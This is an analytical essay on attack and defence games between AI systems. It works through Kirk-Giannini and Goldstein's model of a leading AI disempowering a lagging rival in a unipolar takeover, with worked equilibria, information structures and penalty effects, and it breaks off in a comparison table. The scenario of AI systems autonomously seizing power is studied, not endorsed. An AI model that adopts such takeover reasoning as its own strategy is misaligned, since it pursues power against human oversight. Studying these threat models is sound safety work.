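# Simultaneous and sequential moves in attack and defence games between AI systems

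## Order of moves, information and expected utility

Attack and defence games are game-theoretic models of conflict in which one party decides whether to attack, another decides whether to protect itself, and the result for each depends on both decisions. The players have mostly been armies, firms or people guarding computers, but in *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use AI systems instead. They suppose that one system, the leader, becomes able to disable its rivals before any other does. They ask whether it would attack, and whether a system that arrives later, the laggard, could protect itself in time. If the attack succeeds, the laggard permanently loses its power. This outcome is a takeover, which they call unipolar.

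In their models, each system chooses without knowing how the other has chosen, a simplification they suggest later work could drop. It matters a good deal, because an attacker's decision is easy if it knows its target is undefended but not if it has to guess. A game's information structure specifies what each player knows when it makes each choice. Two games with the same players, actions and payoffs can end differently if their information structures differ.

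### What makes a game simultaneous

A game is simultaneous if each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two competing firms plan marketing campaigns, and one commits to its campaign months before the other. The game is still simultaneous if neither firm knows the other's choice when it makes its own. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018), a computer-security paper about keeping secrets from an attacker, also uses "simultaneous" to mean that the players choose independently, regardless of timing.

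A leader could settle on an attack weeks before the laggard exists, and the game would still be simultaneous if the laggard had to choose without knowing the leader's choice. In an observed-action game, by contrast, one player learns the other's choice before making its own, as chess players do at every turn.

Game theorists draw a tree to show who knows what. Each node belongs to the player who chooses there, each branch is an action, and each path ends in a payoff for every player. At some nodes, chance rather than a player picks the branch, with fixed probabilities. A bare tree can mislead because it has to put one player's node above the other's, so readers will suppose that the player at the lower node knows which branch led there.

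Kuhn (1953), in *Extensive games and the problem of information*, gave a general definition that solves this problem, extending von Neumann's earlier one. It adds information sets, which are groups of nodes, all belonging to one player, that the player cannot tell apart. Since the player does not know which of these nodes it has reached, it must take the same action at all of them. In matching pennies, for example, two people each lay down a coin, and one of them wins if the faces match. The tree can have either player at the top, and both versions describe the same game as long as the lower player's two nodes are in one information set.

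The second player may see the first player's action fully, partly or not at all. Alvim and colleagues describe this range by sorting the first player's possible actions into classes and letting the second player learn only the class. The second player's strategy then assigns a response to each class. The second player learns the exact action if each class contains only one, and learns nothing if a single class contains them all, in which case the expected payoffs are the same as in the simultaneous game.

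A payoff matrix, a table with one player's actions as rows and the other's as columns, does not show the order of moves or what each player observes. Several game trees can share one matrix, so anyone who reasons from the matrix alone can get the wrong answer when order and observation matter.

### Finding the solution

Players in these models choose the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how much a player values a result, and an action's expected utility is the sum of each possible result's probability times its utility. The utilities must show how much better one result is than another, because a ranking from best to worst is enough to choose between certain results but not between a 30% chance of the best result and a guaranteed middling one.

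Another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how information enters the calculation. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten who use the second, and cobras kill one in five who use the third. A pursuer with a gun waits on the far bank and shoots him if he crosses the bridge she has picked. He values survival at 1 and death at 0, and she has the opposite preferences.

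Suppose first that neither player sees the other's choice. If the fugitive had a single best bridge, the pursuer could work out which it was and wait there, so both players need mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. The pursuer's best probabilities give the fugitive the same chance of survival at every bridge. If she waits at the three bridges with probabilities a, b and c, his chances of survival are 1 − a at the safe bridge, 0.9 × (1 − b) at the rocks and 0.8 × (1 − c) at the cobras. Setting these equal, with a + b + c = 1, gives a, b and c as about 40%, 34% and 26%, and he survives about 60% of the time wherever he crosses.

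By the same reasoning, the fugitive's probabilities must make the pursuer indifferent between the bridges. They are about 30%, 33% and 37%, the highest being for the bridge with the cobras. Guarding a bridge helps her only if he would otherwise have crossed it safely, so he has to use a dangerous bridge more often to make it equally worth guarding.

This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one if players can randomise. An equilibrium need not be good for any player, because the definition only requires each strategy to be a best reply to the others.

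Now let the fugitive see where the pursuer is standing before he sets out. The way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts from the last choice and works towards the first. If she stands at the safe bridge, his best reply is the rocks, and he survives 90% of the time. If she stands anywhere else he takes the safe bridge and always survives. She can foresee both replies, so she waits at the safe bridge, and his chance is 90%. If instead she sees which bridge he has stepped onto in time to meet him there, his chance is zero. The bridges, rocks and snakes are the same in all three versions. (The percentages are arithmetic on the encyclopedia's figures.)

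Backward induction also rules out some Nash equilibria that rest on empty threats. Suppose that Cortez, landing in Mexico with a small force, had merely announced that his men would fight to the death. If the Aztecs had believed him and withdrawn, this would have been a Nash equilibrium, because nobody would have tested the announcement and neither side would have had a reason to change its strategy alone. But with ships at hand, the men would have done better to sail away once a battle went badly, so an opponent who reasoned backward from the end of the game would have ignored the announcement. Subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, excludes such equilibria by requiring the strategies to be best replies in every subgame, meaning every self-contained remainder of the game tree, including those that play never reaches.

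According to the encyclopedia, Cortez burned his ships where the Aztecs could see the fire, which removed the option to retreat from the game tree. This was a commitment, which is a fixed choice, or a fixed probability of making a choice, that the rival can see before it acts. If he had burned the ships in secret, his men would still have had to fight, but the Aztecs would have had no new reason to stay away.

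Economists call a game in which one side commits first and the other responds a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a market where one firm acts and its competitor reacts. In Antoine Cournot's older model, the firms choose simultaneously. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, warn that the two models differ less in practice than in theory. The difference can disappear if the rival observes the first move imperfectly or the first mover is only partly committed. Economists call the side that commits first the "leader", but "first mover" is clearer here because the leading AI system may not be the one that commits first.

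### Seeing an act, a plan or a probability

"The laggard knows about the attack" could mean several things, and they don't have the same consequences.

The laggard might see the act itself. In that case the leader has already launched, or has done something else it cannot undo, and the laggard picks its best reply to that act.

The laggard might instead discover a plan, such as an internal schedule that sets the attack for Thursday. The leader can still cancel on Wednesday, and has good reason to if it finds out that the laggard has read the schedule and is setting up a defence. Because the leader has yet to make its final decision, the laggard cannot treat the attack as settled. The same problem arises in cooperation, where game theorists call a promise that nothing enforces "cheap talk". Two prisoners might agree to keep silent, for example, but each then does better by confessing.

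The laggard might instead learn only the probability of an attack. Suppose it can read the leader's decision procedure, which draws a random number and attacks in 40% of cases. The laggard then knows the exact odds but not whether the leader attacks this time, so it has to choose one response for both possibilities. If it could see the leader's act, it could defend when attacked and save its resources otherwise.

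The fugitive loses nothing if the pursuer learns his exact probabilities, because they make every bridge equally good for her, and he still survives about 60% of the time. But if she sees which bridge he is on, he dies. His probabilities are safe to reveal because the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss. In other games, letting a rival see one's probabilities can change the result, and a player may even want to commit to them.

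Alvim and colleagues also distinguish, in computer security, between a random choice whose result stays hidden and one whose result the attacker sees. In one of their examples, a defender picks an encryption method at random while an attacker injects text to find out a secret. Randomising generally helps the defender as long as the attacker chooses its text without knowing the method, even if it learns the method later.

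### A leader, a laggard and four outcomes

A small numerical example can be used to compare information structures directly. The leader chooses whether to attack, and the laggard chooses whether to defend. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from a published model, so the results are not estimates of how real systems behave.

The leader gets 10 for a successful attack, 4 for not attacking and 0 for a failed attack. The laggard gets 10 if it does not defend and the leader does not attack, 8 if it defends and survives, and 0 if it loses its power. An attack on an undefended laggard always succeeds. An attack on a laggard that defends succeeds with probability q = 0.3. This is the chance that the attack lands before the defence is ready, given how long each takes to prepare and how far the laggard trails the leader.

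The order of these payoffs follows what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think plausible. They expect a leader to value victory far above restraint, and restraint somewhat above a failed attack, which wastes resources and invites retaliation. For the laggard, they treat surviving with a defence and not being attacked without one as roughly equal, and both as far better than destruction. The example gives the first a payoff of 8 and the second 10, because a defence uses up resources. Without this small gap, the laggard would never have a reason to leave itself undefended.

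When the leader attacks and the laggard defends, chance decides the result, so each side's payoff in that cell of the matrix has to be an average: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3 for the leader and 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 for the laggard. The other three cells involve no chance. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, build the entries of an attack and defence game in the same way, by fixing a pair of choices and averaging each side's utility over the uncertain outcomes.

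| Expected payoffs (leader, laggard) | Laggard defends | Laggard does not defend |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader attacks** | 3, 5.6 | 10, 0 |
| **Leader does not attack** | 4, 8 | 4, 10 |

The leader's utilities and the laggard's are on separate scales, so we can compare utilities within each system's column, but we cannot add them across systems or conclude that one system cares more than the other. Neither system has an action that is best whatever the other does, so knowing the other's choice is useful to both.

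Three trees fit this matrix. In the first, neither system sees the other's choice. The leader is at the top, with two branches, attack and no attack. Each leads to a node where the laggard decides whether to defend, and both nodes are in a single information set. If the leader attacks and the laggard defends, a chance node follows, where the attack succeeds with probability 0.3. The laggard could equally well be at the top, as in matching pennies.

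In the second tree, the laggard sees the attack. The tree is otherwise the same, but the laggard's two nodes now lie in separate information sets, so it can choose differently at each. This gives it four strategies instead of two: always defend, never defend, defend only if attacked, and defend only if not attacked. The matrix entries carry over only if the laggard sees the attack early enough for a defence begun then to work as well as one begun beforehand. Otherwise q would be higher than 0.3.

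In the third tree, the laggard moves first, although it became capable after the leader. It decides whether to defend, and the leader sees this decision before choosing whether to attack. The leader is therefore the one with two information sets and four strategies.

In all three cases, each system knows the payoffs, the value of q and which tree it is in, and knows that the other knows them too. Banks and colleagues consider such common knowledge often unrealistic, especially in security, where adversaries hide their goals and capabilities. They favour taking one side's point of view and assigning probabilities to everything that side does not know about its opponent, including how the opponent reasons. Common knowledge of the tree can fail as well as common knowledge of the payoffs. A laggard that can see attacks coming may deter a leader that knows this, but a leader that believes the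 laggard cannot will decide as if it were in the first tree.

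## Two AI systems that choose without seeing each other's choice

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein begin with a model that fixes both AI systems' actions. The leader attacks as soon as it can, the laggard defends as soon as it can, and the result depends on which finishes first. They then let each system choose without knowing the other's choice, as in the first of the three trees above.

### The race between attack and defence

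In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, an attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not put up a defence. A defence that is ready in time always works.

The model has four durations. Takeoff time runs from when a system comes into existence until it pursues its goals autonomously and can attack or defend. Lag time (LT) is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the laggard's. Attack time (AT) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack, and defence time (DT) is the same for a defence.

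Suppose we start a clock when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader can attack once its takeoff time and AT have passed. The laggard starts LT later, and then needs its own takeoff time and DT. The attack therefore succeeds if

takeoff time + AT < LT + takeoff time + DT.

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves AT < DT + LT. The laggard therefore has to defend faster than the leader attacks, by enough to make up for its late start.

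In one of the paper's examples, AT is 100, DT is 50 and LT is 51, so the attack lands at 100, just before the defence is ready at 101. If both systems have fewer resources, and attack and defence each take 50% longer, AT rises to 150 and DT to 75, but LT is still 51. The defence is then ready at 126, well before the attack lands at 150. Slowing both systems equally lets the lagging system defend itself in time, because the lag is now smaller relative to the attack and defence times.

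Takeoff time cancels out only because the model assumes it is the same for both systems. If the lagging system had a faster takeoff, it would make up part of its lag. The cancellation also depends on defences being perfect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that the shape of a takeoff matters, since a project with a six-month lead could reach superintelligence before its rival enters the fastest phase of growth. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simple model leaves this out because the systems' relative strength doesn't affect whether an attack gets through. They accept that the shape of takeoff would matter if relative strength did affect this.

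### How likely the attack is to win the race

Nobody knows these durations, so the paper offers two ways to turn guesses about them into a probability of takeover. One is to ask which duration is longest. If either LT or DT is longer than AT, the attack wins whatever the remaining duration is. If AT is the longest, the result depends on whether it is also longer than LT and DT combined.

As an illustration, the paper takes someone who expects the lag to last months and an attack or a defence to take days, with the defence about twice as fast as the attack. This person might assign the following probabilities:

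| Durations, longest first | Probability | Does the attack win? |
|---|---|---|
| LT, AT, DT | 0.70 | Yes |
| LT, DT, AT | 0.20 | Yes |
| DT, AT, LT | 0.01 | Yes |
| DT, LT, AT | 0.01 | Yes |
| AT, LT, DT | 0.04 | Depends on the sum |
| AT, DT, LT | 0.04 | Depends on the sum |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound on the probability of takeover, since the attack might also win in some of the remaining cases.

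The other method gives each duration a probability distribution. Suppose LT averages 15, AT 30 and DT 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. On average, DT + LT is 12 short of AT. If the durations vary independently, the standard deviation of that difference is the square root of 9 + 9 + 1, or about 4.4. The attack then wins only if the difference is nearly 2.8 standard deviations above its average, which has a probability of about 0.3%. With an average lag of 60 and an average attack time of 6, takeover is almost certain. The same inequality can therefore support either forecast, depending almost entirely on the durations assumed.

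Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make what they call a provisional case for inputs that favour the leader. They expect much of the conflict to take place in cyberspace, where attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides invest little. Suppose each side can find only one flaw in the defender's software. The defender is safe only if both find the same one. With much more investment, the defender might find and fix nearly all the flaws, and the advantage could shift. They expect the lag to be shorter if many projects compete and longer if capabilities grow in sudden jumps.

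This seems a reasonable argument for taking a high probability seriously, but it only weakly supports any particular number. It is about how investment affects software security, and gives little evidence of how many days two AI systems would need. The paper was posted as a draft for comment and still seems to be one. The Center for AI Safety's profile page *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* lists a journal for another paper he wrote with Goldstein, but none for this one.

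### What each system has to estimate

A leader that could win the race might still hold back if it doubted that it would win, or if failure would cost it too much. The paper's next model therefore lets each system maximise expected utility. It keeps the roles fixed, so the leader can only attack or not attack, and the laggard can only defend or not defend. (A later version lets either system do both.)

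An attack succeeds if it wins the race or if the laggard never tries to defend. Let S be the leader's own probability that at least one of these is true:

S = P(AT < DT + LT, or the laggard does not defend)

The leader attacks if

S × u(victory) + (1 − S) × u(failed attack) > u(no attack).

The laggard has to compare two expected utilities, using its own probabilities:

- **Defending:** P(AT > DT + LT, or the leader does not attack) × u(successful defence) + P(AT < DT + LT, and the leader attacks) × u(unsuccessful defence)
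- **Not defending:** P(the leader does not attack) × u(undefended, not attacked) + P(the leader attacks) × u(undefended, attacked)

Each system's calculation thus includes an unconditional probability for the other's choice, meaning that the system uses the same probability whichever action it is considering. The leader's estimate of how likely the laggard is to defend doesn't depend on whether the leader attacks, because the laggard cannot see the attack and so cannot respond to it.

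In the running example, q is the probability that AT < DT + LT, which is 0.3. Suppose the leader thinks the laggard will defend with probability 0.5, and that this choice is independent of the durations. Then S is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Victory is worth 10 and failure 0, so attacking is worth 6.5. Not attacking is worth 4, so the leader attacks. If the leader thinks the laggard will defend with probability 0.9, S falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, attacking is worth 3.7, and the leader does not attack.

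### Whether the laggard would almost always defend

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that we should "almost always expect attackers to attack and defenders to defend", unless a failed attack carries a substantial penalty. In their argument about defenders, they assume that survival is equally good for the laggard, and disempowerment equally bad, whether or not it has defended itself.

On these assumptions, the laggard wants only the best chance of survival. It survives if the leader does not attack, and a defence lets it also survive an attack that comes after the defence is ready. Defending has no downside, so it is never worse than not defending, and it is strictly better if the laggard sees even a small chance of such an attack.

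But defending probably does take resources. Later in the same paper, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rank a successful defence slightly below having no defence and not being attacked, since a system that does not defend can use its resources for other goals.

The running example includes such a cost: the laggard gets 8 if it survives with a defence and 10 if it survives without one. Let *a* be the laggard's probability that the leader attacks. Defending is worth 8 × (1 − 0.3*a*), because the laggard loses only if the leader attacks and wins the race. Not defending is worth 10 × (1 − *a*). The two are equal when

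8 − 2.4*a* = 10 − 10*a*,

which gives *a* = 2/7.6 = 5/19, or about 26.3%. A laggard that puts the chance of an attack at 20% gets 7.52 from defending and 8 from not defending, so it leaves itself open.

Defending might cost very little compared with permanent disempowerment. If it cost 0.1 instead of 2, the laggard would defend whenever it thought an attack more than about 1.4% likely, which is close to "almost always". The threshold also depends on how well the defence works. With the original cost of 2 and a defence that usually comes too late (q = 0.92, the figure from the paper's illustration), the laggard would defend only if it thought an attack more than about 76% likely.

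Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that a successful defence also protects the laggard from later attacks. If this protection were worth more than the resources used to defend, the laggard would defend whatever it believed about the leader. A leader that knew this would get 3 from attacking and 4 from not attacking, so it would never attack. In the example, the claim about defenders would then be true and the claim about attackers would be false.

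### Solving the running example

So far, each system's probability for the other's choice has simply been given. A Nash equilibrium ties these probabilities together, since each system's strategy must be a best reply to the other's actual strategy. (The solutions that follow are arithmetic on the example's invented numbers.)

No cell of the example's payoff matrix is an equilibrium. If the leader attacks and the laggard defends, the leader would get 4 instead of 3 by not attacking. If the leader does not attack, the laggard would get 10 instead of 8 by dropping its defence. But if the laggard has no defence, the leader would do better to attack and get 10. And if the leader attacks, the laggard would get 5.6 instead of 0 by defending, which is the first case again.

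Each system must therefore choose at random, as the fugitive and the pursuer did at the bridges. It will do so only if its two actions are equally good, because otherwise it would always take the better one.

The laggard defends with the probability *d* that makes the leader indifferent between attacking and not attacking. Attacking gives the leader 3*d* + 10(1 − *d*), and not attacking gives it 4. Setting these equal gives 10 − 7*d* = 4, so *d* = 6/7, or about 86%.

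The leader, in turn, attacks with the probability that makes the laggard indifferent between defending and not defending, which is the threshold of 5/19 we have already found. The laggard would always defend if the leader attacked more often than this, and would never defend if the leader attacked less often.

An attack meets a defence with probability 6/7, and then it succeeds 30% of the time. An undefended attack always succeeds, so the overall chance of success is 1/7 + 6/7 × 0.3 = 0.4. The probability of takeover is therefore 5/19 × 0.4 = 2/19, or about 10.5%. The leader's expected utility is 4, the same as if it never attacked. The laggard's is 10 × 14/19, or about 7.37.

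The equilibrium can respond strangely when the numbers change. Each row below alters one number and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Leader attacks | Laggard defends | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 85.7% | 10.5% |
| Defending costs the laggard 1 instead of 2 | 13.7% | 85.7% | 5.5% |
| A failed attack is worth −5 to the leader instead of 0 | 26.3% | 57.1% | 15.8% |
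| q is 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 21.7% | 66.7% | 8.7% |
| q is 0.92 instead of 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 92% |

When defence takes fewer resources, the leader attacks less often, but the laggard does not defend more often. This is because a smaller risk of attack is enough to make defending worthwhile for the laggard.

The third row bears on one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's proposals for preventing takeover, which is to increase the penalty for failed attacks, for example through lost trade or retaliation. In equilibrium, a higher penalty makes takeover more likely, because the laggard also knows about the penalty and relaxes its defence, while the leader attacks as often as before. If the leader's estimate of the laggard's defence stayed fixed, a higher penalty could only discourage the leader from attacking.

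Penalties can still help. If a failed attack were worth more than about 1.4 to the leader, the leader would attack every time, even if defence were certain, and the probability of takeover would be 30%. A penalty large enough to prevent this would help a great deal, but raising it further would start to undo the benefit.

In the last row, the leader attacks regardless of what the laggard does, because an attack on a defended laggard is worth 9.2. The laggard still defends, since a small chance of survival is better than none. The leader doesn't need to guess the laggard's choice whenever q is above 0.4. With the example's payoffs, the paper's illustrative figure of 0.92 therefore does lead to the paper's expected result.

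### Where the probability of a rival's choice should come from

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each system its own subjective probabilities and ask what it would do, rather than calculating an equilibrium. They say little about where these probabilities come from, except that the first such systems might estimate the three durations much as humans do if their evidence is similar to ours.

One side of an old dispute holds that a player should treat its rival's choice like any other uncertain event, assigning it a probability from the available evidence and then maximising expected utility. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey sketched this Bayesian approach to games in 1982. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2025) describes adversarial risk analysis, which dates from 2009, as a way of putting that approach into practice.

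Banks and colleagues favour this one-sided method, which is usually used to advise the defender. She may be unsure of her opponent's goals, abilities and way of reasoning, and also of what will happen even after both sides have chosen, such as whether an attack will succeed.

To estimate the probability of an attack, the defender samples many possible opponents, drawing each one's utilities and beliefs from a probability distribution that represents the defender's own uncertainty about them. It then works out what each opponent would do. The share of opponents that attack is the defender's estimate, and the defender chooses its best response to that estimate.

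Suppose, for example, that the laggard doesn't know how much the leader values not attacking, and considers every value from 2 to 8 equally likely. Suppose it also thinks the leader expects a defence with probability 0.5. Attacking is then worth 6.5 to the leader, so the leader attacks if it values not attacking at less than 6.5. The laggard therefore puts the probability of an attack at 4.5/6, or 75%. This is well above the 26.3% threshold, so the laggard defends.

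But if the laggard thinks the leader expects a defence with probability 0.95, attacking is worth only 3.35 and just 22.5% of the possible leaders attack, so the laggard does not defend. Its decision depends on what it thinks the leader expects it to do. In this second case the leader is badly wrong, because it is nearly sure that the laggard will defend.

John Harsanyi's approach, published in 1967, rules out this kind of mismatch while letting players have private information. Each player has a *type*, known only to that player, which fixes its utilities and its beliefs about outcomes. Everyone knows the probability of each type, and knows that everyone else knows it. These shared probabilities are called a common prior. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium assigns every type a strategy that is a best reply to the other players' strategies.

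Harsanyi's approach gives one answer when applied to the same uncertainty about the leader. The laggard is indifferent between defending and not defending only if 5/19 of the possible leaders attack, namely those that value restraint at less than about 3.58. Attacking must be worth that same amount, so the laggard must defend with probability 0.917. The leader's expectation of a defence is now correct, and the probability of takeover is about 9.4%. Each leader knows its own value for restraint and acts on it, so almost none needs to choose at random, and the attack looks random only to the laggard.

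The case for Harsanyi's approach is that a capable opponent can reason too. If the laggard's analysis leads it not to defend, a leader that can reproduce the analysis will attack. Only equilibrium beliefs remain correct when the opponent can reason this way.

One objection to it is that a common prior is itself common knowledge, which adversaries with secrets are unlikely to have. Camacho and colleagues point out that adversaries may also spread false information. Banks and colleagues add that people often do not behave as game theory prescribes, that some games have several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them, and that small changes in the inputs can change the solutions a lot. They do not consider any of these objections decisive.

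In adversarial risk analysis, the defender has to estimate what the attacker believes about her, which may depend on what he thinks she believes about him, and so on. A common way to stop this regress is *level-k* reasoning. A level-0 player does not reason about its opponent, and a player at each higher level chooses the best reply to a player one level below. According to Banks and colleagues, experiments suggest that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. Camacho and colleagues also stop at level 2. Their defender assumes that the attacker maximises expected utility but that he treats her as a non-strategic player.

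In the running example, stopping at a different level of reasoning can reverse the result. Suppose a level-0 laggard defends half the time. A level-1 leader then attacks, so a level-2 laggard defends. A level-3 leader expects this and holds back, so a level-4 laggard does not defend. A level-5 leader therefore attacks, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. If a level-1 leader meets a level-2 laggard, the probability of takeover is 30%. It is zero if a level-3 leader meets the same laggard, and 100% if a level-5 leader meets a level-4 laggard. There is experimental evidence about where people tend to stop, but it is weak grounds for assuming that advanced AI systems would stop in the same place.

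The method also takes a lot of computation, because the defender has to solve the attacker's problem many times before she can solve her own. Camacho and colleagues reduce the computation with a technique called augmented probability simulation. A computer draws random combinations of defence, attack and outcome, more often drawing those that are both likely and good for the defender, instead of calculating the expected utility of every defence separately. Each defence then turns up in proportion to its expected utility, so the most frequent one is the best. If the laggard in the running example thought an attack 50% likely, defending would have an expected utility of 6.8 and not defending 5, and about 58% of the draws would include a defence. The technique also handles conflicts with several stages and continuous choices, and Camacho and colleagues apply it to a disinformation war. The defender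 still has to supply the beliefs used in the calculation.

The two approaches are partly compatible, because a defender who uses adversarial risk analysis can include the possibility that her opponent is looking for an equilibrium. In the running example, a laggard that was certain the leader was doing this would be indifferent between defending and not defending. If it instead assigned even a small probability to the leader always attacking, it would strictly prefer to defend.

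Which approach suits two AI systems better depends on what they know about each other. Systems that understood each other's goals and abilities, and could follow each other's reasoning, would come closer to meeting Harsanyi's conditions than most human adversaries do. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume a single encounter, so the leader and the laggard could not learn from earlier rounds how often the other attacks or defends. They would have to reach matching beliefs by reasoning alone.

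## A defender that knows whether an attack has been planned

A laggard that could find out what the leader had decided would not have to estimate the probability of an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein briefly consider this case when listing assumptions that later work might drop. They suppose it is common knowledge that the laggard will know, when it decides whether to defend, whether the leader has planned to attack. The leader must then use the probability that the laggard does not defend *conditional on* the leader attacking, and the laggard gives probability 0 to the leader not attacking. They do not solve this version of the model.

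The claim that the laggard gives probability 0 to "no attack" is true only if the leader has planned an attack. If the leader has not planned one, the laggard knows this and gives "no attack" probability 1. This affects the result, because a laggard that always gave "no attack" probability 0 would always defend, and would spend resources on a defence it knew it did not need.

### How the two calculations change

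In the simultaneous game, the leader's chance of success was the probability that the attack wins the race or the laggard does not defend. If the laggard will know about the attack, the leader needs that probability on the supposition that it attacks:

S(attack) = P(AT < DT + LT, or the laggard does not defend | the leader attacks)

The vertical bar means "given that". The leader attacks if

S(attack) × u(victory) + (1 − S(attack)) × u(failed attack) > u(no attack).

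Informing the laggard changes only the probability of no defence, given an attack. In the running example's simultaneous equilibrium, the laggard defends with probability 6/7, so an attack succeeds 40% of the time and is worth 4 to the leader. An informed laggard defends against every attack, which reduces the probability of no defence to zero. S(attack) is then q, or 0.3, and attacking is worth 3.

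A leader that kept using the old probability would make the same mistake as a student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. The student decides not to study because studying would be wasted effort whether he passes or fails, but he ignores that studying makes a pass more likely. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the general rule that the states in a decision table must be independent of the acts. If the laggard is watching, "the laggard defends" breaks this rule because the leader's act can affect whether the laggard defends. The table can instead use a policy such as "the laggard defends only if attacked", which the leader's act does not change.

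The laggard's calculation splits into two, one for each thing it might learn:

| What the laggard knows | Expected utility of defending | Expected utility of not defending |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the leader's choice | P(AT > DT + LT, or no attack) × u(successful defence) + P(AT < DT + LT, and attack) × u(unsuccessful defence) | P(no attack) × u(undefended, not attacked) + P(attack) × u(undefended, attacked) |
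| The leader will attack | P(AT > DT + LT) × u(successful defence) + P(AT < DT + LT) × u(unsuccessful defence) | u(undefended, attacked) |
| The leader will not attack | u(successful defence) | u(undefended, not attacked) |

The probability of an attack has dropped out of the last two rows. What remains uncertain is the race between attack and defence.

### Observed attack and observed defence

With the running example's numbers, a laggard that knows an attack is coming gets 5.6 from defending and 0 from not defending, so it defends. If it knows that no attack is coming, it gets 8 from defending and 10 from not defending, so it does not defend. The leader can foresee both responses. Attacking would give it 3 and restraint gives it 4, so it does not attack. The result is no attack, no defence, and utilities of 4 for the leader and 10 for the laggard. (These solutions, like the others in this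 section, are arithmetic on the example's invented numbers.)

The prediction that attackers attack and defenders defend is therefore wrong about both sides. The laggard is safe without a defence because it would build one if it knew that an attack had been planned.

Now suppose the laggard chooses first and the leader sees whether it has defended. If the laggard has defended, the leader gets 3 from attacking and 4 from restraint, so it holds back. If the laggard has not defended, the leader gets 10 from attacking, so it attacks. The laggard therefore gets 8 if it defends and 0 if it does not, so it defends. The leader then refrains and gets 4.

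Takeover has a probability of 10.5% in the simultaneous game and zero in both observed-action games. The laggard prefers either observed-action game to the simultaneous one, where its payoff is 7.37. It does better when it observes the leader than when the leader observes it, because it then has to defend only if an attack comes, rather than every time. The leader's payoff is 4 in all three games. Being observed doesn't reduce that payoff, because attacking was worth no more to the leader than restraint in the simultaneous equilibrium.

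### When the information structure matters

Two conditions have to hold for observation to change the result. (Both take for granted that the leader would attack a rival it knew to be undefended, and that the laggard would rather defend than lose its power.)

One condition is that the laggard must prefer surviving without a defence to surviving with one. Suppose instead that both were worth 10 to it. The laggard would then be certain to defend if there were even a tiny chance of an attack, and the leader would prefer restraint, so no equilibrium of the simultaneous game could include attacks. The leader would refrain and the laggard would get 10, whether or not either could see the other's move.

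The other condition is that a defence, if the leader knows about it, must be enough to deter the leader. This requires

q × u(victory) + (1 − q) × u(failed attack) < u(no attack),

which we can rearrange as

q < (u(no attack) − u(failed attack)) / (u(victory) − u(failed attack)).

In the example, the right-hand side is (4 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.4, and q is 0.3, so the condition holds. It fails if q is 0.92, the figure from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustration. The leader then gets 9.2 from attacking even a defended laggard, against 4 for restraint. The leader therefore attacks, the laggard defends, and the probability of takeover is 92%, whether the laggard sees the attack, the leader sees the defence, or, as in the simultaneous game, neither sees the other's move.

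Knowledge is worth so little in that case because 0.91 of the 0.92 comes from situations in which the lag is longer than the attack time. The attack then lands before the laggard has finished its takeoff, so the laggard never gets to use what it knows.

If both conditions hold, observation can still have a large or small effect. In the simultaneous equilibrium, the probability of takeover is the leader's probability of attacking times the attack's chance of success. That chance always equals the threshold just derived, because the leader must be indifferent between attacking and not attacking. If defending lowered the defender's payoff by 0.1 instead of 2, the leader would attack only 1.4% of the time, so the probability of takeover would be about 0.6%, and observation could reduce it by no more than that.

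A penalty for failed attacks can deter the leader when the laggard sees attacks coming. In the simultaneous equilibrium, lowering the value of a failed attack from 0 to −5 made takeover more likely, because the laggard relaxed its defence. A laggard that sees attacks coming has no reason to take that gamble, so the probability of takeover stays at zero. The same penalty raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6. If q were 0.5, a leader facing no penalty would attack even though the laggard was watching, because the attack would be worth 5. With the penalty, the attack would be worth 2.5, and the leader would hold back. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that any of the generalisations they discuss would change the predicted effect of harsher penalties for failure, and they seem to be right about observed attacks.

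They also propose giving each system less information about its opponent's capabilities, so that the leader is less confident of winning the race. This could work if the leader would otherwise have put q at 0.9 and now puts it at 0.35. It could also backfire, since a leader that would have learned that q was 0.1 might guess 0.5 and attack. They expect the first effect because a well-informed leader would probably be fairly confident of winning. The secrecy should cover only capabilities, because if it also hid the leader's decision, the laggard would again have to guess whether an attack was planned, and the 10.5% would return.

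### Seeing in secret

The leader refrains from attacking because it expects the laggard to see the attack and respond. If the laggard can see the attack but the leader does not know this, the leader chooses as it would in the simultaneous game. The table compares the possibilities, assuming that a system unaware of the other's advantage plays its equilibrium strategy from the simultaneous game.

| Who sees what | Leader attacks | Laggard defends | Takeover | Utilities (leader, laggard) |
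|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's choice | 26.3% | 85.7% | 10.5% | 4, 7.37 |
| The laggard sees the attack, and the leader knows it will | Never | Never | 0 | 4, 10 |
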